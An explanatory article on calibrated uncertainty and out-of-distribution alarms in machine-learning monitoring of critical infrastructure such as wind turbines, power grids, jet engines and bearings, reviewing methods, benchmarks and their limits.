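# Calibrated uncertainty and out-of-distribution alarms for AI monitoring of critical infrastructure

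## What does AI monitoring of infrastructure do, and why do changing conditions matter?

AI monitoring of critical infrastructure uses machine-learning models to analyze sensor data from power plants, electricity grids, wind farms, waterworks and bridges, and to warn people when equipment may be failing. Engineers train the models and measure their error rates on past records. Those error rates may no longer hold when conditions change, for example when winter comes, a technician replaces a sensor, a pump wears, or an operator runs a turbine harder than before.

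Calibrated uncertainty and out-of-distribution alarms are two ways of dealing with this. A model with calibrated uncertainty gives probabilities that match how often the predicted events happen. An out-of-distribution alarm signals that the input is unlike the data used to train or test the model, so the model's output may be unreliable. It differs from a fault alarm, which signals that the equipment itself may be failing.

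### From sensor to operator

A wind turbine's SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system collects measurements, such as the temperature of a gearbox bearing, and sends commands. *Change-point detection in wind turbine SCADA data for robust condition monitoring* (Letzgus, 2020) notes that modern systems often record more than 100 signals once a second, but analysts typically get only ten-minute averages because of storage limits and access restrictions.

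SCADA systems already compare each sensor reading with fixed limits. This catches obvious problems, but as *Automatic Anomaly Detection in Offshore Wind SCADA Data* points out, a bearing that warms steadily or a circuit that slowly loses pressure typically stays within the sensor's normal range. A temperature that is ordinary at full load in July may be worrying at light load in January. Engineers therefore train a normal behaviour model on records from healthy equipment to predict, for example, bearing temperature from power output, rotor speed and outside air temperature. The residual is the measured value minus the predicted value. If the model predicts 62 °C and the sensor reads 69 °C, the residual is +7 °C.

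Other monitors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a whole set of readings and then rebuilds it. Trained only on healthy data, it should rebuild healthy readings well and faulty ones badly. But *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) argues that a flexible network can rebuild certain faulty states as accurately as healthy ones, so the residual stays small and the monitor misses the fault.

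Software next turns the residual into a score, a number for how unusual the observation is, and compares it with a threshold. One common recipe takes the average score of healthy data and adds a multiple of its standard deviation. Suppose the score is simply the residual, healthy residuals average zero with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the engineer picks a multiple of three. The threshold is then 6 degrees, and the reading above raises an alarm. (Conformal prediction sets thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, under an assumption about the order of the data.)

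A false-alarm rate that looks low per reading can still mean too many alarms per year. Ten-minute averages give 52,560 readings a year for each signal, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% of healthy readings means about one false alarm a week per signal. Across the 600 signals that Letzgus studied, the same rate would mean more than 31,000 a year, enough to overload a control room.

The last step in monitoring is for a person to inspect the equipment. PG&E (2026), a Californian utility, describes a machine-learning model flagging a possible wiring problem on a circuit in Nevada County. A troubleshooter found melted insulation at a transformer, and crews replaced it before it could start a fire. By its own count, the company has made 1,484 such "good catches" since 2025, but this figure doesn't measure how many alerts sent crews to equipment with no fault.

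### Detecting, diagnosing and forecasting

An alarm on the bearing means only that its temperature differs from the model's prediction. Engineers call this step anomaly detection, or fault detection when the aim is to establish that a fault exists. Fault diagnosis looks for the cause, such as poor lubrication, a cooling problem, or just a bad sensor. Prognosis, or failure forecasting, estimates the component's remaining useful life, the time or number of operating cycles left before it fails. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026), a literature review, adds health assessment, which estimates the system's present condition or its risk of failure.

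These tasks need very different data. Records of healthy operation are enough to train a detector. A diagnostic model generally needs labelled examples of each fault, and a model that learns prognosis from data needs histories that run up to failure or close to it, which few plants have. Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* that manufacturers design industrial equipment to run reliably, and that degradation often takes months or years to become an observable fault. Sun and Fink (2025) note in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* that most datasets collected from hydropower plants, chemical works and railways contain very few faults or none. Deliberate testing cannot fill the gap, because no test campaign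 can cover every combination of component, control setting and operating condition in which a fault might arise.

This scarcity also makes monitors hard to judge. An engineer with two years of healthy records can estimate the false-alarm rate for that period fairly well, but may have only a handful of faults from which to estimate the share missed. Letzgus cites several studies in which models detected developing malfunctions early, often months before a costly failure, so the approach can work, though its miss rate is much harder to establish.

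### Oak Ridge's grid monitor

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, is developing a tool that both detects and diagnoses problems, mainly arcing, in which electricity jumps an air gap between a power line and a poor conductor such as the ground. According to the laboratory's *New AI-enhanced tools detect electrical arcing, reduce wildfires*, the poor conductor keeps the current from rising noticeably, so circuit breakers do not trip and the arc can persist until it ignites something.

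*AWARE*, a technical description from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, explains how the tool of the same name processes measurements of grid current. The software isolates abnormal behaviour, identifies the most affected phase (one of the alternating currents the line carries), and locates short disturbances within the longer recording. A machine-learning classifier then assigns each disturbance a type. Some types are faults, while others, such as a motor starting or a capacitor switching, are part of ordinary operation. The operator receives a report with the number of disturbances, their types and estimated durations, and confidence metrics.

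The developers trained the tool on a public library of more than 5,700 recorded waveforms and tested it on a small utility data set. They compared its detections with historical outage records at Southern California Edison, a large utility, and report a strong correlation, without giving a figure. They are now validating it on five years of Edison's field data and building a version trained on that data. A test of its accuracy, speed and sensitivity on a demonstration circuit is planned. According to the announcement, the algorithms raised "waveform signal strength" from 6 to 72 percent in a test on real utility data. This measures how clearly a disturbance stands out, not the rate of detections or false alarms.

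*Detecting Anomalies for Fire Prevention in Distribution Systems* (Joo, Annalicia and colleagues, 2024) reported high accuracy in identifying arcing from high-resolution waveforms. But in an April 2026 presentation, *Event-Type Identification in Distribution Grids Using Synchro-waveform Measurements from Adjacent Infrastructure*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and its sensor-making partner, GridVisibility, called their demonstration of event classification "just the first step" and listed warnings of incipient faults as a future goal.

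Edison also has a system called AWARE, which it built in-house, according to T&D World's *SCE Accelerates Fault Detection with the Power of AI*. AWARE appears to be separate from Oak Ridge's tool, but how the two relate is unclear because the accounts conflict. The magazine describes continuous automated analysis, while an Edison engineer says in Oak Ridge's announcement that the utility has no automated way to process its recorder data quickly.

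### Calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

A tool is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it labels 100 disturbances as arcing with 80% confidence each, about 80 should turn out to be arcing. Neither of Oak Ridge's descriptions includes such a comparison for its "confidence metrics". Even a good result would cover only the circuits and months tested, and the tool could be poorly calibrated on a different grid or in a dry season.

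A model can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or chance that more training data would not remove. For example, two ten-minute periods can have the same average power and air temperature, but gusts may load the gearbox differently and leave the bearing a degree or so warmer in one of them. Ten more years of the same averages would not remove that variation, although faster recording might explain part of it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more relevant data would reduce. For example, a turbine commissioned in April has no record of running at −20 °C, and one cold winter would provide much of the missing data.

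Distribution shift is any change between the data used to build or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. Here *x* stands for the inputs, such as load and air temperature, and *y* for the outcome, such as bearing temperature. In covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs, *P(x)*, change while the relation *P(y | x)* stays the same. In a heatwave, for example, the air is hotter than before, but the bearing still responds to load and air temperature in the same way. The model may still predict badly because it never learned the relation at those temperatures. In concept shift, *P(y | x)* itself changes, so the same load and air temperature now give a different bearing temperature.

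### Where shift comes from

Seasons and new load regimes mostly change the inputs. Jensen and colleagues show how this can make an alarm unreliable even when the model still separates healthy from faulty recordings. They trained a monitor for a laboratory motor rig without any data from one load level, 2 newton-metres, and found that the scores of healthy test recordings differed systematically between loads. Detection stayed good when they evaluated each load separately, but no single threshold worked for all loads. Their rig had three fixed, known loads, which is an easier case than a plant where load varies throughout the day.

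Sensor drift and sensor replacement change the reading while the machine stays the same. Deliberate manipulation does too, but the attacker chooses the false values and can choose ones that keep the residual small.

Ageing and maintenance change the machine. In one of Letzgus's examples, technicians replaced a cooling fluid during scheduled maintenance, and the gearbox bearing ran clearly hotter afterwards. A model trained before the change would then produce large residuals in any weather.

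Finally, because new and refurbished machines have little history, a company may monitor them with a model from an older machine in its fleet. Sun and Fink warn that differences in environment and use often cause high false-alarm rates and poorer detection. Similarly, *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) reports that engineers often have to design and train a separate model for each industrial fault-diagnosis application. Oak Ridge's decision to retrain on Edison's own recordings is consistent with these findings.

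Such changes are common. Letzgus examined 600 signals from 33 turbines at three sites over about two and a half years and found lasting or temporary breaks in exactly one-third of them. More than half of the gearbox signals had at least one. The causes included severe drift in outdoor temperature sensors and, at one wind farm, systematic disturbances in the temperature sensors of the motors that turn the blades. He marked the breaks by hand, using maintenance records and data from neighbouring turbines, and the proportions may differ for other turbine types. Breaks also damage training, because a model fitted across one learns a blend of two states, one of which may be a fault.

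### Fault or novelty?

Faults and new operating conditions can both produce data unlike the healthy data the model learned from, so unfamiliarity alone cannot separate a failing machine from a healthy one in new conditions. Classifying the change as covariate shift or concept shift does not reliably separate them either. Besides the bearing with the new coolant, Letzgus shows a turbine whose hydraulic oil grew steadily hotter after a hydraulic fault. In both cases the relation between operating conditions and temperature changed, which is concept shift, and the residual rose and stayed high.

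*Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for a steel mill, using a simulator built from real measurements. When the mill starts rolling a new product, thickness and rolling settings change, and the data can look just like data from a failing component. If the software treats every such change as a fault, the mill pays for stoppages and maintenance it doesn't need. If the software adapts automatically to every change, it may adapt to a real failure and stop raising alarms. Sun and Fink raise the same objection to models that update themselves on incoming data. The steel-mill system detects the change, adapts, and shows how much each sensor's contribution to the model's output has changed, so that an expert who also knows about recent repairs can decide whether the change is a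 failure.

Some extra information helps, within limits. Sun and Fink separate control variables, which operators or controllers set, from sensor measurements, and assume that a change in the controls does not necessarily indicate a fault. This deals with a new load setting, but it would not have explained the coolant change if no control variable moved. Jensen and colleagues assume that a machine judged healthy just before a change of load is still healthy just after it. This is convenient for an experiment, but the assumption is weakest when it matters most, because a heavier load can break a worn part. Letzgus uses the maintenance log, the same signal on at least five neighbouring turbines, and the direction of the change, since a failing component seldom runs cooler.

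In the table, "familiar" means that load, weather and settings resemble the training data.

| | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy equipment | Small residual, no alarm. Carry on, with the usual scheduled inspections. | An out-of-distribution alarm, perhaps with a false fault alarm. Treat the prediction as unreliable, keep the fixed safety limits active, check logs and neighbouring units. Add the data to the healthy baseline only after an engineer confirms that the machine is sound. |
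| Faulty equipment | Large residual, fault alarm. Inspect, diagnose and repair. | One alarm or both. Check the same records, inspect promptly, and keep the data out of any retraining. |

*Modeling Normal Is All You Need* stresses that the faults most valuable for early warning can leave every sensor within its usual range and disturb only the relations between sensors. A faulty machine in familiar conditions may therefore raise no alarm. The paper also notes that a single autoencoder tends to raise alarms on rare but valid operating regimes, and that these false alarms reduce operators' trust.

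When conditions are unfamiliar, the operator does not know which row of the table applies. In either case, the operator first has to get evidence from outside the model, if necessary by sending someone to the machine, and keep automatic updates from using the new readings in the meantime.

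## What does a calibrated fault forecast tell an operator?

When a monitor finds a developing fault, the operator has to decide whether the machine can run until a convenient repair date. Several forms of forecast can help.

The probability of a failure within a set period, such as a 4% chance that a pump fails in the next 30 days, helps an operator make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to inspect the pump. An inspection that costs *c* and would prevent a loss *L* is worthwhile when the probability of failure exceeds *c/L*. At €1,000 per inspection and €20,000 per failure, the break-even probability is 5%, so the inspection can wait.

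An operator can use a forecast interval for remaining useful life to schedule maintenance. Suppose the forecast gives a pump a 90% chance of failing between day 40 and day 110, a 5% chance of failing earlier and a 5% chance of failing later. Only one in twenty pumps with this forecast should fail before day 40, so the operator can wait for a planned shutdown on day 30 but not for one on day 90.

A full distribution gives the probability *F(t)* of failure by every future day *t*. If a failure costs *C*<sub>f</sub> and a planned repair costs *C*<sub>p</sub>, the expected cost of scheduling the repair for day *t* is *F(t)*·*C*<sub>f</sub> + [1 − *F(t)*]·*C*<sub>p</sub>. The planner weighs the rise in this cost as the repair is delayed against the value of the extra running time. The other two forms of forecast can be derived from the full distribution, but the distribution is the hardest to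 get right because the decision often depends on the small probabilities of early failure.

All of this assumes that the forecast is calibrated, and a number between 0 and 1 may not be. In *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities*, Alavi, Shojaeinasab and colleagues (2026) used a set of neural networks to classify laboratory bearings as healthy or faulty. They did not check whether the networks' output was calibrated, and they warn that an output of 0.5 means only that the classifier is unsure, not that the bearing has a 50% chance of being faulty. Comparing such an output with *c/L* would be meaningless.

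### Calibrated but useless

The usual measure for probabilities is the expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer sorts *N* forecasts into bins by their stated probability and computes

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |fₖ − pₖ|

where bin *k* holds *nₖ* forecasts, *pₖ* is their average stated probability and *fₖ* is the share of them in which the failure happened. For intervals with limits *Lᵢ* and *Uᵢ* and true values *yᵢ*, the matching measure is coverage:

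Coverage = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[Lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ Uᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 when the true value lies inside the interval and 0 otherwise. A 95% interval should have coverage of about 0.95.

Neither measure improves when a forecast better separates the machines that will fail from those that won't. If 20 of 1,000 pumps will fail within 30 days, forecast A can give every pump the base rate of 2% and have an ECE of zero, but it's useless for choosing which pumps to inspect. Forecast B gives 40 pumps a probability of 40%, and 16 of them fail. It gives the other 960 about 0.4%, and four fail. Its ECE is also zero. At the costs above, an operator with forecast A inspects nothing and pays €400,000 for 20 failures. With forecast B, the operator spends €40,000 on inspections and €80,000 on the four remaining failures, assuming inspectors find every fault in the pumps they inspect.

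A proper score does separate the two. "Proper" means that, on average, nobody can improve the score by stating anything other than the true probabilities. One example is the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ)

Here *p(yᵢ)* is the probability, or probability density, that the forecast assigned to what happened. Lower scores are better, so forecast B (0.053) outperforms forecast A (0.098).

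Chen and Zeng (2026), in *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning*, give a real case, though with photographs of welds instead of sensor readings. Their test set had 100 defects among 4,552 images, a base rate of 2.2%. A network with ordinary training had an ECE of 0.0096 but found only half of the defects. The same network, trained with extra weight on defects, had a worse ECE of 0.0234 but found 91%. Because defects were so rare, a program that gave every weld a defect probability of zero would also have a low ECE, about 0.022, which is slightly better than that of the network that found 91%.

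Calibration is still useful. Both detection rates come from choosing the likelier class for each weld, which is a poor rule when a missed defect costs 3,000 units and a false alarm 30. Under the full table of costs, sending a weld to a person is cheapest when its defect probability is between about 0.7% and 41%. When Chen and Zeng let the software pick the cheapest action, the average cost per image fell from 33.9 to 9.4 for the better-calibrated network. It rose from 7.5 to 9.2 for the other network, as you would expect if that network's probabilities were wrong.

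Chen and Zeng also tried temperature scaling, a common fix that divides a network's raw outputs by a single number chosen to improve the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out data. It raised the average cost in all eight scenarios. They suspect that the good welds, which outnumbered defects 45 to 1, had the most influence on that number. For an operator, calibration matters most near the break-even probability, and an average over all forecasts can hide errors there.

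### How a model produces the spread

Quantile regression trains a network to output chosen percentiles of remaining life. For percentile *τ*, the penalty, called pinball loss, is *τ* for each cycle of underestimation and 1 − *τ* for each cycle of overestimation. At *τ* = 0.05, the penalty for an overestimate is 19 times that for an equal underestimate, so training pushes the output down until only about 5% of the training examples fail earlier than predicted. Adding the 95th percentile gives a 90% interval. The interval's width reflects only aleatoric uncertainty, and *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the interval has no guaranteed coverage on a finite sample. Conformal prediction can add such a guarantee under exchangeability. Quantile regression takes about as much compute as one ordinary network.

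A variance network predicts a mean *μ* and a variance *σ²* for each input. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which for a normal distribution is (*y* − *μ*)²/(2*σ²*) + ½ log *σ²*, plus a constant. Predicting a larger variance reduces the first term, which penalises error, but increases the second.

A deep ensemble consists of *M* such networks with different random starting weights. Its forecast is the average *μ*\* of their means, and its total variance is

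σ\*² = (1/M) · Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) · Σₘ (μₘ − μ\*)²

The first term averages the noise that the networks predict and estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second measures how far the networks disagree and estimates epistemic uncertainty. This method requires training, storing and running *M* networks.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't memorise its examples. The Monte Carlo version also does this during use and runs each input many times, and the formula above then applies to the runs instead of the networks. Training takes less computation than for an ensemble of similar networks, but each forecast takes many runs. The spread also depends on the share of the network the engineer chooses to switch off. *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (Basora, Viens and colleagues,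 2023) cites the criticism that this share does not depend on the data, whereas epistemic uncertainty should.

Evidential networks need even less computation to run. In *Deep Evidential Regression* (2020), Amini and colleagues trained a single network to output four numbers that describe a distribution over possible means and variances. Simple formulas convert these numbers into estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so one pass through the network is enough. But the training data contain only outcomes, with no correct values for epistemic uncertainty, so the estimate of it depends heavily on a penalty that the designer adds. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin concluded in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2023) that the method is a heuristic, not an exact measure of uncertainty.

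None of these methods ensures that the spread widens as inputs get further from the training data. Gaussian processes and distance-aware networks are designed to do this.

### Tests on engines and bearings

Researchers usually compare forecasts of remaining life on C-MAPSS, a NASA data set of simulated jet engines that run until they fail. Each engine has 21 sensor signals and three operating settings per flight cycle. The simplest of the four subsets has 100 training and 100 test engines, one operating condition and one type of fault. The hardest has 249 training and 248 test engines, six operating conditions and two types of fault. The test recordings stop before failure, and the model has to forecast how many cycles remain. C-MAPSS provides run-to-failure histories, which power plants rarely have, but it doesn't include power-plant data.

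Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, tested a variance network on C-MAPSS and reports that its 95% intervals covered 93.5% to 95.2% of true values. This coverage is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. On the simplest subset, the average predicted standard deviation is 8.4 cycles, which gives an interval of about ±16.5 cycles, but the root-mean-square error is 16.2 cycles. If the errors were normally distributed, that interval would cover roughly 69% of true values. Much wider intervals for the hardest engines might explain part of the gap.

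Sharma also turned the forecasts into maintenance decisions. Of the 100 test engines, 25 had 30 cycles or fewer left. The model flagged 24 of these, along with three others, so 89% of its alerts were correct. In a fleet where only one engine in 100 is that close to failure, about four in five alerts would be false at the same error rates.

Some published bands are not meant to show the full uncertainty. *Toward accurate RUL and SoH estimation using reinforced graph-based physics-informed neural networks* (2025) plots a "95%" band on C-MAPSS that reflects only the differences between ten training runs. The band narrows towards the end of an engine's life because the runs' predictions move closer together. It leaves out the noise in the engine's life, so there is no reason to expect 95% of failures to fall inside it.

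The fullest comparison of methods here uses N-CMAPSS, a newer, more realistic version that simulates engine wear using recorded flights. Basora and colleagues trained all their models on 33 engines and tested them on 21 others. All the models shared the same underlying network design. They included Bayesian neural networks, in which every weight is a probability distribution instead of a number.

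| Method | Typical error (cycles) | NLL | Calibration error | Average stated spread (cycles) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five variance networks | 8.2 | 2.37 | 0.063 | 10.7 | about 7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.5 | 2.40 | 0.071 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Single variance network | 8.3 | 2.52 | 0.049 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Bayesian network, "radial" version | 8.6 | 3.18 | 0.051 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
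| Bayesian network, "Flipout" version | 8.2 | 5.01 | 0.089 | 8.6 | 20.6 |

The calibration error in the table is the root-mean-square gap between stated and observed frequencies. The ensemble takes five times as long to train as a single network.

The methods are about equally accurate, and the one that needs the least computation is the best calibrated. The ensemble and dropout overestimated their uncertainty, which wastes some of an engine's useful life, while the Flipout network's intervals were too narrow. Basora and colleagues point out that the NLL favours methods whose intervals are too wide over those whose intervals are too narrow, so its ranking isn't neutral either. Calibration also varied widely between groups of engines, which the overall averages didn't show. The single variance network was very well calibrated on short-haul engines but far too confident on long-haul ones, although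 long-haul engines made up most of the training data.

More recently, Srinivasan, Andresen and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics*, compared a sensor-based network with a model that knows only an engine's age. The age model fits a Weibull curve, a standard distribution of lifetimes, to past failures. They also combined the two. If *F* is the time of failure, *W* the accumulated wear and *S* the sensor readings, the rule is

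P(F | W, S) ∝ P(F | W) · P(F | S) / P(F)

Dividing by *P(F)* keeps the model from counting the baseline twice. The rule assumes that wear and sensor readings are independent once the engine's true health is known.

On three subsets of N-CMAPSS, the sensor network's 95% intervals covered only 80%, 89% and 85% of true values. The age model's intervals covered 100% after rounding, because they were too wide. The combined model's intervals were the narrowest and covered 86%, 95% and 95%. The age model had smaller errors than the sensor network on two of the three subsets, even though it gives every engine of the same age the same forecast. A sensor model should at least beat that baseline before anyone relies on it. Each subset had only four to six test engines, and for one engine even the combined model's 99% intervals covered 81% of true values.

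Rankings of methods don't carry over reliably between problems. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), an ensemble of ten networks predicted car-bumper crashes more accurately than dropout, but its intervals were far too narrow. Dropout achieved full coverage with a tenth of the training. In Basora and colleagues' benchmark, the ensemble's intervals were instead too wide.

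Bearing tests use real bearings, but very few of them. The PRONOSTIA rig, which *Local-Global Feature Mixer and Trend-Guided Consistent Learning for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) describes, produced 17 run-to-failure histories under three combinations of speed and load. It recorded vibration for a tenth of a second every ten seconds. The XJTU-SY set has 15 bearings, and *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) notes that they come from accelerated tests, so they wore faster than in normal service. Thousands of recordings from one bearing still describe only one failure. With one forecast per bearing, 95% intervals should miss about one of the 17 PRONOSTIA failures, and intervals that really cover only 85% should miss two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

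### Forecasts for unfamiliar machines

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested several methods of estimating uncertainty on image, text and advertising data. Calibration got worse as the data moved further from the training set, and good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee good calibration after a shift. Ensembles generally performed best under shift.

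Basora and colleagues found a worse failure with sensor data from three simulated test engines whose wear went beyond anything in the training data. Forecasts for these engines were inaccurate and badly calibrated, yet every method, including the ensemble, assigned them slightly less uncertainty than forecasts for the other engines. An operator who relied on the uncertainty as a warning would have trusted these forecasts more than the others. These results come from only three engines, which is a small sample.

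In the same benchmark, engines with fan wear were the hardest to forecast, and all the methods assigned them more uncertainty, with good calibration. These engines had been just as hard to forecast in training. The models had learned where forecasting was difficult, but this didn't help them recognise wear they had never seen.

Alavi and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on laboratory bearings that is more favourable to ensembles, which often detected out-of-distribution signals well and stayed robust to noise. The type of shift may matter, since added noise changes the signal, while unfamiliar wear can produce readings that resemble familiar ones.

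### Separating noise from ignorance

Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025) use the two kinds of uncertainty differently in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*. Their system has several residuals, each of which should react to some faults and not others. When a residual raises an alarm, the software rules out every explanation that would have left that residual unchanged. A false alarm is especially harmful because it can lead the software to rule out the true explanation.

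An ensemble of variance networks predicts each sensor value, and the variance formula above splits the uncertainty. The software then applies these rules to each residual *r*:

- If epistemic uncertainty exceeds a limit, the software reports "out of range" and ignores the residual. The limit leaves out the most extreme 1% of the training data.
- If epistemic uncertainty is below the limit and |*r*| is at most 2.576·*σ*\*, the software draws no conclusion. It does not declare the machine healthy.
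- If epistemic uncertainty is below the limit and |*r*| is larger than 2.576·*σ*\*, the software reports a fault.

If the residuals follow a bell curve, the factor 2.576 gives false alarms on 1% of healthy observations. Because *σ*\* changes with the input, the threshold is higher when the signal is naturally noisy.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the system on a simulated pair of water tanks, the exhaust-cleaning system of a heavy truck, and the air supply of a petrol engine on a test bench. In the table, false alarms are the share of fault-free observations for which the software ruled out "no fault", and missed faults are the share of faulty observations for which it did not.

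| System | Decision rule | False alarms (%) | Missed faults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | Fixed threshold | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| | Variable threshold | 1.2 | 15.1 |
| | Variable threshold and epistemic limit | 1.2 | 16.8 |
| Truck exhaust | Fixed threshold | 15.0 | 36.5 |
| | Variable threshold | 3.8 | 47.9 |
| | Variable threshold and epistemic limit | 3.7 | 50.9 |
| Petrol engine | Fixed threshold | 2.5 | 34.6 |
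| | Variable threshold | 0.5 | 35.9 |
| | Variable threshold and epistemic limit | 0.5 | 38.4 |

Nearly all of the fall in false alarms came from the variable threshold. The epistemic limit barely changed the number of false alarms and raised the share of missed faults by two to three percentage points. Its benefit is in diagnosis, because a fault in one part of a machine can push the inputs of an unrelated residual outside the training range, and the limit then stops that residual from raising a misleading alarm. In the water tanks, it cut the average rate of these misleading alarms from 9.1% to 2.2%. The drop was much smaller in the two real systems, from 4.7% to 4.0% in one and from 0.7% to 0.4% in the other.

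Mohammadi and colleagues also report that a combined "detection error" was lower with the epistemic limit than without it in all three systems. But their formula counts wrongly excluded explanations only to the extent that the software detects the fault. A system that never raised an alarm would have zero error, so the measure cannot show that the gain outweighs the extra missed faults.

A one-class support vector machine, a simpler tool that draws a boundary around the training inputs, did about as well as the epistemic limit it replaced. The combined error was lower for the tanks and the truck but higher for the engine. The researchers explain that an ensemble can miss a change in any input that had little influence during training, since its members may all ignore that input.

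In principle, an operator could use the separation, responding to high aleatoric uncertainty with a wider safety margin or a better sensor, and to high epistemic uncertainty with an inspection and more data. But Mohammadi and colleagues tested the software's decisions, not those of people. Basora and colleagues' results also suggest that displaying both numbers might add little. In the two engines for which they plotted the split, aleatoric uncertainty made up most of the total, and epistemic uncertainty stayed fairly constant as the engines approached failure.

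The separation is also imperfect. What counts as noise depends on the inputs. Gusts, for example, count as noise when the inputs are ten-minute averages, which hide them. Outside the training range, the predicted noise is an extrapolation. Even the diagnosis system mixes the two, because its threshold uses the total variance *σ*\*², which includes the disagreement between networks as well as the noise.

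Researchers also disagree about which method best separates the two kinds of uncertainty. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori in which ensembles did best. Basora and colleagues did not try to separate the two for their ensemble, because they thought its five networks, all with the same design, were too similar for their disagreement to mean much. They recommended dropout or the radial Bayesian network instead. Networks that share a design and training data can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that conditions are familiar. Strong disagreement is still a good reason to check the machine.

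## What should a model predict where it has no data?

A turbine has never run above 80% load, and its operator wants to know how hot a bearing will get at full load. An engineer would want the model to be conservative, but "conservative" can mean three things. The model can give a wider interval around the same central forecast. It can move the central forecast to the safe side, towards a higher temperature or a shorter remaining life. Or it can give no forecast and leave the question to a person.

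A forecast that errs on the safe side for one decision can be unsafe for another. An engineer deciding whether to raise the load is safer with a temperature forecast that is too high. But a fault alarm compares the sensor reading with that same forecast, so an overestimate can hide faults. If a healthy bearing would run at 95 °C and the cautious forecast is 110 °C, a failing bearing at 108 °C reads 2 °C below the forecast.

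### Why ordinary networks stay confident

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output max(0, *t*) for an input *t*. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and in each region its raw outputs are linear functions of the input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that as an input keeps growing in almost any direction, the probability a ReLU classifier gives to one class approaches 1. The input eventually enters an outer region that it never leaves, where each class's score changes at a constant rate, so one score's lead over the others grows without limit. The proof assumes a mild condition that trained networks almost always meet.

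Suppose that at the edge of the training data, the model's score for "healthy" is one unit higher than its score for "faulty", giving "healthy" a probability of 73%, and that the gap grows by one unit for every 10 points of load. The probability of "healthy" is then 95% after 20 points and 99.8% after 50, even though no readings support it. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, and neither does a rule that rejects low-confidence outputs, because the confidence is high. The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Real sensors have a finite range, so it doesn't establish that a particular monitor will be overconfident at full load.

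*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly the opposite on eight image and text datasets. As inputs became less familiar, the networks' outputs moved towards a constant, often close to the best prediction possible without looking at the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, so the fixed numbers added at each layer dominated the output. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including inputs altered by an adversary, and they cannot yet say when the pattern will hold.

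The two results concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Hein and colleagues scaled an input up, which resembles running a machine at higher load. Most of the inputs that Kang and colleagues tested had unfamiliar patterns, which may be closer to a new kind of vibration. None of their data came from plant sensors.

Even a network that reverts to a constant may not make cautious predictions. For a classifier, the constant is the proportion of each class in the training data, and plant data are nearly all healthy. With Chen and Zeng's weld data, a network that reverted completely would give any unfamiliar image a defect probability of about 2%. Under their costs, that is high enough to send the weld to a person, but a rule that picks the more likely class would pass it.

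Later work has fixed parts of the problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that outweighs the original ones far from the data. For networks that predict a number, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that the outputs of infinitely wide networks can grow without limit outside the training data, and that one layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network, keeps them bounded. In small experiments, ordinary networks continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while the normalised ones quickly levelled off. Levelling off isn't necessarily safer, because if the bearing does get hotter with load, the ordinary network's straight line may be more accurate.

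Good results on past data can't show which prediction is right outside that data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) uses a sine wave and a polynomial that are almost identical over one period and diverge outside it. Over any finite range of data, infinitely many processes agree to within a chosen tolerance but differ by arbitrary amounts outside that range. *Into the danger zone* (2026) notes that trained networks in scientific applications often extrapolate successfully much further than the pessimistic guarantees imply, and asks which assumptions about the true relation make this possible. A plant engineer therefore has to make an assumption about how the plant behaves outside the recorded data and be able to defend it.

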